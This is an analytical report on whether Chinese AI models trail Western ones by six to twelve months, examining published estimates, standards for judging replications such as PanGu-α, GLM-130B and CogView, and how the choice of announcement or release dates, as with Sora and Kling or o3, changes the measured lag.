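# Is Chinese deep learning six to twelve months behind? The estimate and how to test new results against it

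## The claim and where it comes from

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that trains large neural networks on data. It underlies chatbots such as ChatGPT, image generators and most of what the press now calls AI. A few companies, nearly all American or Chinese, build the most capable systems, and people who follow the field often say that Chinese systems are six to twelve months behind Western ones.

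The claim has two parts. The first is that when a Western developer produces a notable result, a Chinese developer matches it, often only in part, about six to twelve months later. The second is that this delay stays roughly the same from one result to the next. Most of the disagreement concerns the second part, because if a nine-month delay shrank every year, Chinese developers would soon lead instead of remaining permanently in second place.

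### What the terms mean

Economists call a claim of this kind a stylised fact, meaning a rough regularity that people accept as true enough to reason from, though single cases depart from it. For example, schooling raises lifetime earnings, even though some people with doctorates are badly paid. According to the reference entry *Stylized Facts*, the term goes back to the Cambridge economist Nicholas Kaldor, who discussed it in a conference paper given in Corfu in 1958 and published in 1961. Kaldor argued that recorded facts have too many snags to summarise accurately, so a theorist should be free to "concentrate on broad tendencies, ignoring individual detail". The theorist could then look for a hypothesis to explain those tendencies without vouching for their historical accuracy.

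Skidelsky (2017), in *Stylised Facts*, quotes that passage and defends the method, but he grants that one criticism has some force. People committed to a set of stylised facts find it hard to notice when a trend breaks, and policies justified by those facts may cause the break. In AI, for example, if Washington restricts chip exports because it believes China is months behind, the restriction may change the size of that gap.

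In this report, the frontier is the best performance any developer has shown by a given date on a given measure, so mathematics and video generation have separate frontiers, which different companies may hold. A lag is the time between one group reaching a level of performance and another group reaching it. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators use to compare models. A full replication is a later system that outsiders have confirmed matches the original across the tasks that made it notable. A partial replication matches the original only in some respects, such as size, method or a few benchmarks.

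The size of the lag depends on how models are compared, as Huawei's PanGu-α, a Chinese-language model of April 2021, shows. OpenAI had announced its text generator GPT-3 in May 2020, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). PanGu-α had 207 billion, but *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) reports that Huawei's team stopped training it after some 40 billion tokens, or fragments of words. Training used 796 petaFLOP/s-days of computation, a little over a fifth of GPT-3's 3,650. For that reason, the essayist Gwern Branwen listed it as "a partial replication" in his *April 2021 Gwern.net newsletter* (2021). In Ding and Xiao's sample, the first Chinese model with a reported training computation above GPT-3's is Yuan 1.0, which the server maker Inspur released in October 2021. The lag behind GPT-3 was therefore eleven months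 by size and more than sixteen by computation, though neither figure measures how well the Chinese models wrote.

In practice, "Chinese" and "Western" refer to where a model's developer is based, regardless of the researchers' nationality or the origin of the chips. This rule is easy to apply to DeepSeek or OpenAI but harder to apply to joint projects. Ding and Xiao's 26 Chinese models include NÜWA, an image and video generator that Peking University built with Microsoft Research Asia, an American-owned laboratory in Beijing. Another of the 26 came from Alibaba and two Canadian institutions. "Western" nearly always means American. Most datasets compare China with the United States, and count Google DeepMind, a London laboratory with a Californian parent company, as American or British. That choice can affect a comparison between China and the United States alone, but not one between China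 and the West as a whole.

### Who has said it, and on what basis

Searches of forum comments, newsletters and policy papers found no original source for "six to twelve months". The figure seems to have become accepted through repetition. By November 2024, a six-month version was familiar enough that Branwen treated it as the common view in *The State of Chinese AI* (2024) and argued against the conclusion people drew from it.

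Earlier figures were larger. In February 2021 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who then chaired a national commission on AI and security, told a Senate committee that "we are one or two years ahead of China, not five or 10". He later described this as his personal opinion, according to Fox Business' *Former Google CEO*. But at the same hearing he put China well ahead in face recognition, according to the South China Morning Post's *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt stresses 'urgency' in countering China on artificial intelligence*. In his written testimony, *Emerging Technologies and Defense* (2021), he also called China a peer in some areas of research.

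A few months later the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced WuDao 2.0, with 1.75 trillion parameters. Engadget's *China's gigantic multi-modal AI is no one-trick pony* described it as seemingly able to do everything GPT-3 could and more, a year after GPT-3. Ding and Xiao later challenged that comparison because WuDao 2.0 was a series of separate models under one name, its benchmark results were not necessarily comparable with GPT-3's, and no paper clearly described the 1.75-trillion-parameter model. They judged the top Chinese models of 2020 to 2022 to be "not far behind", based on model size and English-language benchmarks, but gave no figure in months.

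Many more estimates in months followed. The security company Recorded Future published one in *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), which also assessed funding, regulation, talent, the spread of the technology, computing power and model performance. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave CNBC his impression, which investingLive reported in *China just months behind US AI models, DeepMind CEO says* (2026). Kyle Chan gave another in testimony to a committee of the House of Representatives. *US vs China frontier model Elo over time*, a set of personal notes published online, used Elo ratings, a method from chess that turns wins and losses into a single score. NDTV reported a comparison by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, between Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and American companies' closed models.

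| When | Who | Lag stated | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Eric Schmidt, in Fox Business | one to two years | personal opinion |
| Mid-2021 | Engadget, on WuDao 2.0 | about a year behind GPT-3 | mainly parameter count |
| April 2023 | Ding and Xiao | "not far behind" | model size and benchmarks |
| November 2024 | Alarm cited in *The State of Chinese AI* | six months | common impression |
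| May 2025 | Recorded Future | three to six months | analysts' assessment |
| January 2026 | Demis Hassabis, in investingLive | "a matter of months" | impression |
| April 2026 | Chan | "several months or more" | expert testimony |
| Mid-2026 | *US vs China frontier model Elo over time* | six to nine months | Elo ratings |
| 2026 | AISI, in NDTV | four to seven months; six to ten for most of 2025 | tests of open-weight models on cybersecurity tasks |

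The estimates in the table cover different things, so the drop in the third column from two years to a few months doesn't show that the lag shrank. Schmidt spoke about AI as a whole, before chatbots were a mass product, while AISI tested one kind of model on one kind of task. Half the entries aren't based on any measurement. The popular version is even less reliable. DW wrote in 2026 that China had gone from "up to five years behind" to a few months, but Schmidt had expressly rejected the five-year figure in 2021, and starting from it makes the catch-up look more dramatic.

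The more recent measurements also differ on whether the lag is shrinking or growing. In AISI's figures, it has shortened since 2025. The Elo notes report two lines with similar slopes and staggered starts, which fits a constant delay, and say the data don't really show China catching up faster. The Decoder covered an evaluation by CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, under a headline saying that China is falling behind. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks models over several years, puts the average lag at about seven months, within the six-to-twelve-month range.

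### Always six months behind

Branwen's essay of November 2024 began as a reply to the economist Scott Sumner, who had asked whether low prices for advanced chips in Chinese wholesale markets meant weak demand or widespread evasion of American sanctions. Branwen answered that they mostly meant weak demand, then sketched what he called an extreme bear case on Chinese AI. He was arguing against alarmed claims that China is "just 6 months behind" and about to leap ahead.

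He first argued that China probably had hundreds of thousands of Nvidia H100 processors, but in small lots, some of a dozen and some of a thousand. Training a frontier model takes a very large number of them in one place, under one owner, running without faults for three months or more. The export controls work by making such a data centre hard to assemble, and smuggling in a few chips at a time doesn't solve that problem. Scattered chips are enough to train small models and run existing ones, so Chinese companies end up competing on price, with profits near zero.

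He also argued that because there is little profit to be made, Chinese laboratories polish existing models and copy Western results, which is less risky than trying new ideas. Their targets at the time were GPT-4's coding skills, the video generator Sora and the image generator Midjourney. He said founders are cautious too, because investors can hold them personally liable when a start-up fails and the political climate punishes conspicuous success. He thought these causes were fundamental enough that lifting the sanctions would not change the outcome.

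Together, these points describe a follower that catches up with each achievement only after the frontier has moved on. Branwen accepted the alarmists' number but drew the opposite conclusion from it. The arithmetic supports him in one respect, because the size of a lag doesn't show how fast the follower is moving. Suppose the frontier advances steadily and a follower is six months behind. To draw level in two years, the follower must make thirty months of progress in twenty-four, moving 25 per cent faster than the leader throughout. Anyone who predicts that China will leap ahead therefore needs a separate argument that it will move faster than the leader, since being only six months behind doesn't show that it will.

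The essay is less consistent about what comes next. Branwen wrote that China would go on being six months behind, but also that the obstacles might grow with each increase in scale, which would lengthen the lag. He wrote that a couple of keen research groups can match a model trained on 128 processors, but perhaps not one trained on a million. If the obstacles do grow this way, the estimate holds only while frontier models stay cheap enough to copy.

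"I don't necessarily believe all this too strongly", he wrote, since China is far away and he knows no Mandarin. He meant to keep the position until the other side produced better arguments and could explain why people in 2024 were still repeating forecasts from 2019 of imminent Chinese leadership. He left readers with questions to ask themselves six, twelve and eighteen months later, and also asked where the deep learning from the European Union, Japan or South Korea was. That last question deserves more attention than it gets, because being six months behind is a poor result only when the comparison is with the United States.

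### The charge of underestimation

Within weeks of the essay, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a language model, and in January 2025 it released R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The releases shocked many people in the West who had never heard of DeepSeek. Perhaps the best-known complaint about those who had not expected them is *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a post, apparently from 2025, on LessWrong, a forum about careful reasoning and AI risk.

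Its author collected predictions by prominent members of that community, including that no country outside the West posed an appreciable risk, and that China had neither the resources nor the interest to compete in building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities. The author considers the errors forgivable, but wants an explanation of why they all underrated Chinese skill, Chinese priorities and the ability of Chinese companies to advance under a heavy-handed state, and why hardly anyone went back to correct them. Random errors would have gone in both directions, so this pattern suggests a shared picture of China that new evidence was failing to change, which is the danger Skidelsky saw in stylised facts.

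The idea of the perpetual follower is open to this serious charge, because if every Chinese success counts as catching up, no success can count against the idea. In the comments, the author asked what result would make Branwen and his defenders admit they had been wrong, and proposed that both sides agree on a threshold in advance.

The list of predictions is weaker evidence than the author wanted. The author had a case to argue and chose the predictions after the fact, and several concern what the Chinese government wants rather than how well Chinese models perform. One commenter replied that V3 and R1 had not advanced the frontier of capability, though they might have increased the capability that a given sum of money buys. He also conceded that part of Branwen's essay had aged badly. Another asked whether anyone had ever doubted that China could follow fast. When challenged for evidence,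 the author wrote that Chinese models led on many mathematics and coding benchmarks, and definitely beat the best models in the world from a year earlier. If Chinese models do lead on those benchmarks, that contradicts the claim of a lag. Beating the previous year's best models only restates the claim, since it means that Chinese models are less than twelve months behind.

The two camps therefore disagree less about where Chinese models stood in 2025 than about what would change their minds. The author asked for a threshold to be set in advance and received one concrete proposal, but it concerned how far governments had taken control of computing power, which does not help measure the lag in months. Setting a threshold that does requires knowing whether the lag is stable or the averages hide a trend; which date to count from, since a laboratory may finish, announce and release a model months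 apart; and what evidence would justify revising the estimate up or down.

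## What counts as a replication

Setting such a threshold requires first defining what counts as a match, because the measured lag depends heavily on the definition. The Chinese lag behind GPT-3 was eleven months by parameter count but a little over twenty-six months by scores on English tests.

People who announce or dispute a match rely on at least five standards. From the loosest to the strictest, they are:

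1. Size: the later model has at least as many parameters as the original.
2. Method: it works in the same way.
3. Chosen benchmarks: it equals the original's scores on tests that its own developer picked and ran.
4. Outside tests: it equals the original's scores on tests that somebody else picked and ran, preferably with questions no developer has seen.
5. Usefulness: people who use it for the tasks that made the original notable find it as good.

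The order of the criteria is approximate, because a small model can be as useful as a large one and still fail on size. Only outside tests and usefulness can establish a full replication, while the other three criteria show a partial one at most.

News reports mostly use loose standards such as parameter count, because a developer can state that number on the day it announces a model. Outsiders can't start finding out what the model is good for until the developer gives them access, and they may then need months.

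### A bigger model than GPT-3

GPT-3 was notable because it could do many kinds of tasks with few or no examples in its prompt. *PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced Huawei's model, called this revolutionary for applications because developers no longer had to label many examples and retrain a model for each new task. A replication of GPT-3 should have the same ability.

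Huawei's team and its partners built three versions of PanGu-α, with 2.6, 13 and 207 billion parameters. They tested the two smaller ones on a range of Chinese-language tasks, such as reading comprehension and filling in missing words. They found that the smallest beat CPM, an earlier Chinese model of the same size, on most tasks. They published no task scores for the largest, but gave its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. This was 15.59, against 17.69 for the 13-billion version. They also printed samples of the largest version's writing, and judged roughly 90 per cent of its output acceptable in the genres it handled best, including poetry and summaries. None of these results compares PanGu-α with GPT-3.

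Zeng and colleagues also wrote that their models were still under-trained, because the prediction error was still falling when training ended. The paper contains conflicting evidence about how much text the largest model had processed by then. Its training curves show about 40 billion tokens, the figure Ding and Xiao used, compared with 300 billion for GPT-3. But a table lists the size of each text source and the number of times the model went through it, which together imply about 318 billion tokens. The table is weak evidence, since its percentages don't match its counts. It may describe a full training schedule that the team had not completed.

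The difference matters a great deal, as a formula that DeepMind published in March 2022 shows. The formula estimates a language model's prediction error, L, from its number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens in its training, D:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first term is error that no model can remove. The other two shrink as the model grows and as it trains on more text. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens give an error of 2.00. PanGu-α's 207 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens give 2.19, about the same as a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens. If PanGu-α did train on 318 billion tokens, the formula gives it about the same error as GPT-3. DeepMind fitted the formula to its own models, so it gives only a rough estimate for a Chinese-language model from Huawei. Even so, a model's parameter count means little unless we also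 know how much text it was trained on.

### The trillion-parameter model

WuDao 2.0, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3, but it used only some of them to process each token. GPT-3 is a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. WuDao 2.0 used a mixture-of-experts design, in which some layers contain many separate sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to one or a few of them. A developer can therefore increase the parameter count by adding experts while barely changing the computation for each token.

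Two models from Alibaba show that a model can have far more parameters than another without using more computation in training. Ding and Xiao list M6-T, from May 2021, at one trillion parameters and M6-10T, from October 2021, at ten trillion. Both are mixtures of experts, and their estimated training computation is the same. M6-10T had 57 times as many parameters as GPT-3 but used about a fifty-seventh of the computation. The WuDao 2.0 release included a language model, CPM-2, with a dense version of 11 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts version of 198 billion.

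Mixture of experts is a respectable design, and DeepSeek later used it for V3. Extra experts let a model store more, but a mixture of experts and a dense model with the same number of parameters are not equally capable. It would be fairer to compare parameters active on each token, training computation or test scores, but outsiders had no good way to do so without a clear paper on the WuDao model. WuDao 2.0 therefore counts, at most, as a match in size.

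### The first matches on performance

A 2022 survey applied a stricter definition. To count as "GPT-3-like", a model had to be dense, predict text one token at a time, use at least 10^23 arithmetic operations in training (about a third of GPT-3's total), and train on roughly enough text for its size. Thirteen models had qualified by September 2022. To count as a replication, a model also had to come from a developer who had set out to replicate GPT-3, and perform about as well as GPT-3 overall. The survey judged performance mainly from published benchmark scores, allowing for differences in training data, size and computation.

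Only two projects had clearly set out to replicate GPT-3. EleutherAI, a collective of independent researchers, released GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022, but it was much smaller than GPT-3 and clearly worse. Meta succeeded in May 2022 with OPT-175B, about 23 months after GPT-3.

The survey's author also judged that GLM-130B, which Tsinghua University and the start-up Zhipu announced in August 2022, was probably better than GPT-3. GLM-130B works in both English and Chinese, so its developers could compare it with GPT-3 directly. They reported a lead of about one percentage point on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, four on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, and nine on a shortened version of BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks. The developers chose those three comparisons, and the survey's author had spent only about two hours on the model, so the evidence supports nothing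 stronger than "probably".

Yuan 1.0 is harder to classify. Its training used 4,095 petaFLOP/s-days of computation, slightly more than GPT-3's. The survey's estimate that it was likely to be about as capable in Chinese as GPT-3 was in English is based on that figure, not on a test.

| Model | Developer | Published | Months after GPT-3 | What it matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | Huawei and partners | April 2021 | 11 | parameter count |
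| WuDao 2.0 | BAAI | June 2021 | 12 | parameter count, in a different design |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | October 2021 | 16 | parameter count and training computation |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | 23 | size, method and overall performance |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua and Zhipu | August 2022 | 26 | scores on three chosen English benchmarks, with fewer parameters |

On performance, the Chinese model came three months after Meta's. DeepMind was faster than Meta. Its Gopher model, which the survey judged better than GPT-3, finished training in December 2020, seven months after GPT-3 appeared, but DeepMind published nothing about it for another year.

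### DALL·E and CogView

OpenAI announced DALL·E, a model that draws pictures from written descriptions, in January 2021. In late May, researchers at Tsinghua, Alibaba and BAAI published CogView, which does the same from descriptions in Chinese. The gap was less than five months, shorter than the usual estimate of six to twelve months.

CogView and DALL·E work in nearly the same way. Each compresses pictures into grids of codes from a fixed dictionary; CogView turns 256 by 256 pixels into 32 by 32 codes. To make a new picture, a GPT-style network predicts the codes one at a time from a description, much as a language model predicts words, and a decoder turns the finished grid into a picture. Both teams generated many pictures for each description and kept the best, but OpenAI chose with a separate model, CLIP, while the Chinese team retrained CogView itself to choose. CogView matched DALL·E's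 method but was a third of its size, with 4 billion parameters against 12 billion.

Comparing the pictures was harder, because DALL·E worked in English and OpenAI had not released it. Ding, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *CogView*, used MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with English captions. They machine-translated 30,000 of the captions into Chinese and had CogView illustrate them. They scored the results by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much an image-recognition network's responses to a set of generated pictures differ from its responses to a set of real photographs, so a lower score is better. They read DALL·E's scores off the graphs in OpenAI's paper.

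On unblurred pictures, CogView and DALL·E nearly tied, scoring 27.1 and 27.5 (lower is better). The researchers then followed OpenAI in blurring both the generated pictures and the photographs, and at the strongest blur CogView scored far better, 23.6 against 85.0. They could only guess why, suggesting among other things that DALL·E had trained on many cartoons and rendered images, whose textures differ from those of photographs, and that CogView had trained for longer. They had also raised the contrast of CogView's pictures before scoring them, which may have affected the result.

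Even the tie is poor evidence that the models were equally good. DM-GAN, an older system, scored 26.5 on unblurred pictures, better than either model, yet human judges in the same study ranked it last. FID is also a weak test of whether the translated captions worked, because it compares two whole sets of pictures, so a realistic picture of the wrong thing does little harm to the score. Translation probably didn't handicap CogView much, since about half of its training text was also machine-translated from English.

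Ding and colleagues considered human judgement much more persuasive than these scores, so they asked fifty-nine people to compare CogView's pictures with those of three older systems and with real photographs that had passed through CogView's own compression. The participants chose CogView's picture as the best 37 per cent of the time and the photograph almost 60 per cent. The comparison did not include DALL·E because outsiders could not use it.

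CogView therefore matched DALL·E's method and its score on one benchmark, but nobody outside OpenAI could establish more while the company kept DALL·E private. Under a strict standard, any developer that withholds a model prevents others from showing that a follower has caught up with it. The right entry for such a case is "unknown", since missing evidence of a match is easy to mistake for evidence of a lag.

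### Parallel work

CogView may also not have been a copy. Ding and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had "independently proposed the same idea" and released its model first. Ming Ding, who led the work (and is not the Ding of Ding and Xiao), said in an interview with Harris (2022, *CogView*) that his team had finished the code and a small version of the model before OpenAI released DALL·E. The announcement still changed the project, because the team saw how similar OpenAI's ideas were and quickly asked for more resources to train a large model on more data.

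Ding had an interest in not looking like an imitator, and he was speaking about a year after the events. But his team solved a training problem differently from OpenAI, which it would have had less reason to do if it were simply copying. Large models usually train in 16-bit arithmetic, which is fast but can't hold very large numbers, and models that mix text with images tend to produce them. OpenAI's engineers kept the most sensitive quantities in 32-bit and rescaled others layer by layer. The Chinese team instead changed the network to keep the numbers small, adding an extra normalisation step to each block and reordering one of the calculations. Ding told Harris that OpenAI's paper was not yet out when his team was working on this.

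If his account is right, the interval of under five months is the time it took to enlarge a model that already worked. A team starting from nothing in January would have needed longer, though we can't tell from the dates how much longer. If OpenAI had held DALL·E back until June, CogView would have come out first, and the same research would have put China ahead. CogView might have been smaller in that case, because the team would have had less reason to ask for more resources.

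The same caution applies to Western followers. DeepMind had begun scaling up its language models before GPT-3 appeared, though GPT-3 gave the project an extra push inside the company. Gopher's seven-month lag, like CogView's five-month lag, is therefore not a reliable measure of copying speed.

Whether to count parallel work depends on how the lag estimate will be used. An estimate of how far Chinese models trail on a given date should include CogView, because it doesn't matter how the developers reached their results. Only projects that began after a surprising result was announced help predict how long the Western company behind it will keep its lead. An average that mixes the two kinds of project will make copying look faster than it is.

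Dated code, earlier small models and different solutions to the same technical problem help to distinguish parallel work from copying. Anyone inclined to treat the Chinese video generator Kling as a copy of OpenAI's Sora, for example, should look for this evidence first. Many cases will be mixed, like CogView, where the idea was independent but a rival's announcement prompted the scale-up.

### Who chooses the standard

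One objection to strict standards is that a sceptic can always find a stricter one. When PanGu-α overtook GPT-3 in size, critics said that size was misleading. When CogView overtook DALL·E on FID, CogView's own lead author said that such measures were notoriously bad. Both criticisms were correct, but if every correction lengthens the estimated Chinese lag, the choice of standard is starting to depend on the answer. Loose standards can be abused to understate the lag, as the headlines about WuDao 2.0 showed.

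The best defence is to fix the standard in advance, as the LessWrong author proposed, and to apply it to Western followers as well. PanGu-α was the first announced dense model larger than GPT-3, so by size a Chinese group beat every Western follower. Anyone who finds that conclusion implausible has to give up size as a standard for every group. By overall performance, GLM-130B took 26 months, but Meta took 23 with far more money than a university laboratory, so the 26 months don't suggest a serious Chinese weakness.

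The developer being Chinese therefore doesn't explain most of that delay. Some of it was due to the difficulty of the work, and some to lack of interest. Google took about 18 months to finish training PaLM, its first published dense model larger than GPT-3, though it probably could have used as much computation as OpenAI from the start. A former Google engineer doubted that this had been a priority. The late followers also had an easier job. The 2022 survey estimated that the final training run cost about $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B, mainly because newer chips did more computation per dollar.

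Comparing GLM-130B with Meta's OPT-175B favours China, but DeepMind's Gopher, the best Western follower, was far ahead of GLM-130B. The choice of Western follower therefore has to be fixed in advance too, so that nobody can pick the one that gives the lag they want. A claim about the frontier should be tested against the best follower.

Requiring that a developer meant to replicate the original makes sense in a study of copying, but in a measure of capability it would exclude Gopher and Yuan 1.0, however good they were. Requiring English scores would also have excluded Yuan 1.0, which Inspur built for Chinese. Testing each model in the language its developer built it for, on tasks of similar difficulty, is fairer. So is waiting for a bilingual model such as GLM-130B, though the wait adds to the measured lag.

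A usable standard specifies the tasks that made the original notable, the tests and languages, who will run the tests, and how close a score must be to the original's. It should also say how to classify a model that is still being tested. Outsiders need time to examine a new model, so under a strict standard the most recent Chinese releases will always appear not to have matched the original, and so will the most recent Western followers. Once a model passes, its lag should be measured to its release date, because the time evaluators take doesn't reflect the developer's speed.

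## Which dates to compare

A company may announce a model months before releasing it. OpenAI showed its video generator Sora to the public almost ten months before selling access to it. The choice of dates alone can therefore change the estimated Chinese lag by several months if one model's announcement is compared with another's release.

### Seven dates

A result can carry up to seven dates, usually in this order:

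| Date | Usually public? | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Start of work | rarely | whether the project was a copy, and how long it took |
| End of training | sometimes, long afterwards | what the laboratory could do |
| First internal use | rarely | when the laboratory's own staff could work with the model |
| Announcement or paper | yes | what the developer had shown |
| Limited access | usually | when some outsiders could try it |
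| General release | yes | what ordinary users could have |
| Release of weights | yes, if it happens | when anyone could run or alter the model without the developer |

The right date depends on who is asking. A company choosing software needs the date of general release, because it can't use a model that has only been announced. An official judging whether export controls are working needs to know what Chinese laboratories can do, so needs training dates, which are among the hardest to find. Someone worried that criminals will strip out a model's safeguards needs the date the weights were released, because the developer can't take them back once people have downloaded them.

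Many Chinese models have two release dates close together, one when the developer offers access and one when it publishes the weights. Simon Willison, a programmer who tracks these releases on his blog, reports that Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) gave GLM-5.2 to paying subscribers on 13 June 2026 and published the weights three days later (Willison, 2026). Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, put Kimi K3 online in mid-July and published the weights on 27 July. Gaps this short hardly matter when the lag is several months, but the choice of date matters more when a developer holds the weights back, as Alibaba did with Qwen 3.7 Max in May.

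### The matching rule

The lag is the time from the first Western system at a given level to the first Chinese system at that level, measured with the same kind of date for both.

Comparing the same kind of event on both sides keeps a developer's release schedule from distorting the lag. If we count from a Western announcement to a Chinese release, we add the time the Chinese company took to release its model to the public. If we count from a Western release to a Chinese announcement, we subtract the time the Western company took to release its model.

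The second part matters because the newest or most famous Western model is rarely the first at its level. For example, Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, a week after OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, so a journalist could have reported that China was a week behind. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) instead looked for the first American models to reach Kimi K3's overall level, and dated them to between four and five and a half months earlier.

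Mixing dates makes sense only when we want to measure how fast a developer copies a model, rather than the lag. We should then count from the announcement of the original, when the developer first heard of it, to the end of training on the copy. If the developer copied by distillation (training a model on another model's outputs), the count should start later, when the developer first had access to those outputs.

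### Sora and Kling

Sora is the best-known case in which the choice of date changes who is ahead. OpenAI announced it on 15 February 2024, and Fortune (2024) covered the excited reaction the next day. TechNode's *Kuaishou unveils Sora-like model, claims it can generate two-minute videos* (2024) reported that Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, introduced a similar system called Kling on 6 June. OpenAI did not put Sora on general release until 9 December, when it published *Sora is here* (2024).

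Kling was about four months behind Sora by announcement and four and a half months ahead by public access, since Kuaishou opened it to everyone on 25 July. People who conclude from the dates above that the lead was about six months are comparing Sora's general release with Kling's limited release in June. Caixin Global's *Kuaishou unveils a rival to Sora that produces video from text* (2024) noted at the time that Kuaishou was still letting people in by invitation.

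| Kind of date | Sora | Kling | Kling's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 15 February 2024 | 6 June 2024 | 3.7 months behind |
| Limited access | February 2024, for a small group | from 6 June 2024, by application | about four months behind |
| General release | 9 December 2024 | 25 July 2024 | 4.5 months ahead |

The middle row is the least useful, because "limited access" covers very different arrangements. OpenAI gave a group access to Sora mainly for testing and safety, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI’s Sora AI Video Generator Arrives* (2024). Kuaishou received over a million applications for Kling and had let in more than 300,000 people by late July (Kuaishou, 2024). A writer for the newsletter China Report got in with a Chinese phone number, a place on a waiting list and an extra form. An ordinary person could therefore hope to use Kling in June, but not Sora.

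Sora may also be the wrong Western system for the bottom row. China Report mentioned that Luma AI, an American start-up, released a similar model to the public one week after Kling's announcement. If Luma's model was as good as Kling, the first Western general release at that level came in mid-June, about six weeks before Kling's, and China would have a short lag instead of a lead of four and a half months. But the similarity is one newsletter's description, and comparing the models properly would require testing both.

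The released products also differed from the companies' earlier demonstrations. OpenAI released Sora Turbo, which was much faster than the February model, and admitted that it often got physics wrong. Kuaishou had announced videos of up to two minutes, but in July it was advertising an increase to ten seconds for videos made from text, along with a tool for extending them. The table therefore compares demonstrations in its top row and products in its bottom row.

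Kling reached general release first partly because OpenAI chose to wait. OpenAI said it wanted to give society time to develop norms and safeguards, but also that it was still trying to make the technology affordable. If the February model was too slow or expensive to offer widely, Kuaishou deserves some credit for running a video generator for hundreds of thousands of people by July. The dates don't show how quickly Kuaishou could copy Sora. Kuaishou said on its website that its own team had developed Kling using technology similar to Sora's, but no starting date is public, and the team may have begun before February.

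### Was Vidu a Sora clone?

Shortly before Kling appeared, Andrew Burns argued on LessWrong that commenters there were underrating China. He said China already had a Sora clone called Vidu, made by the start-up Shengshu. Branwen replied that Vidu was just a video generator, one of many that researchers had published over several years, including Google's Imagen Video and Phenaki. He thought Vidu's sample videos were clearly worse than Sora's, even though they relied heavily on easy shots in which the camera moves across a still scene.

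Branwen was in effect applying the second part of the matching rule. Vidu was years late if the achievement is making any video from text, since older Western systems could already do that, and it had not managed to make video as good as Sora's. Burns's comparison made the lag look very short because it held Vidu to the lower standard but used Sora's later date.

The weak part of Branwen's answer is the evidence on quality. He compared clips chosen by Shengshu with clips chosen by OpenAI, and only OpenAI's small group could try Sora. His judgement may well have been right, but at that stage anyone could judge only what each company had shown.

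Burns felt vindicated when Kling came out, because people had told him only a month earlier that China couldn't make video like Sora's. He also suggested that American companies were reluctant to release new models before the November election, which would explain part of the Chinese lead in general release. OpenAI did release Sora about a month after the election, but that timing also fits the reasons OpenAI gave.

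### The two versions of o3

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024. It published benchmark results but did not say when customers could use the model, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details o3 reasoning model with record-breaking benchmark scores* (2024). OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025.

Epoch AI's data for comparing American and Chinese models list the December 2024 date as o3's publication date and the April 2025 date as its release date. In the same data, o3 scores 146.76 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. By 1 December 2025 the best Chinese score was 145.28, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Epoch treats scores within one point of each other as equal, so Qwen3-Max was about half a point short of matching o3. The lag behind o3 was therefore unfinished, and its full length would be at least 11.4 months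 counted from the December date or 7.5 months from the April date.

The two dates belong to different models, whereas with Sora the choice was between an announcement and a release. The evidence comes from ARC Prize, a non-profit that tests AI systems on visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. In December it tested the model OpenAI had just announced. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports scores of 75.7 per cent at ARC Prize's normal spending limit and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computation.

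ARC Prize tested the released o3 model in April, and it scored 41 per cent on the low setting and 53 per cent on the medium one. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (ARC Prize, 2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed this was a different model from the December preview. The released model could take in images, which the preview couldn't, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. It also had less computation to use on each answer. The Decoder added that the released model was smaller and had a different architecture.

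The drop in scores probably exaggerates the difference in ability. OpenAI had trained the preview on some of ARC Prize's puzzles but had not directly trained the released model on them, and the preview's scores came from very expensive runs. Still, the two models should be treated as separate systems.

The April model scored 146.76, so the unfinished lag is 7.5 months. The figure of 11.4 months combines the April model's score with the December model's date. To measure from December, we would have to use a score the December model achieved, such as its 75.7 per cent on the puzzles, and look for the first Chinese system to match it. Epoch AI also uses the April date when it calculates the gap.

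The same mistake can favour China. Alibaba first published a model called Qwen Plus in February 2024, but the version with an ECI score (130.82) dates from April 2025. Combining that score with the earlier date would wrongly suggest that Alibaba had matched Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 130.00, four months before Anthropic released it. Companies often keep a product's name while replacing the model behind it, so each score should be paired with the release date of the exact version tested.

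### The hidden interval

Even matched public dates leave out the time a laboratory has a model before announcing it. We rarely know how long that is, but we know part of it for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that staff spent 24 hours checking an early version for dangerous behaviour before making it widely available inside the company on 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April.

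The finished model probably waited six weeks at most. Laboratories save several versions of a model during training, and Anthropic describes the February one as the "first early version". Most of the published results come from the final version, and the early one may have been weaker. However, the early version must have existed for at least a day before the February date, and Anthropic doesn't say when training began or ended.

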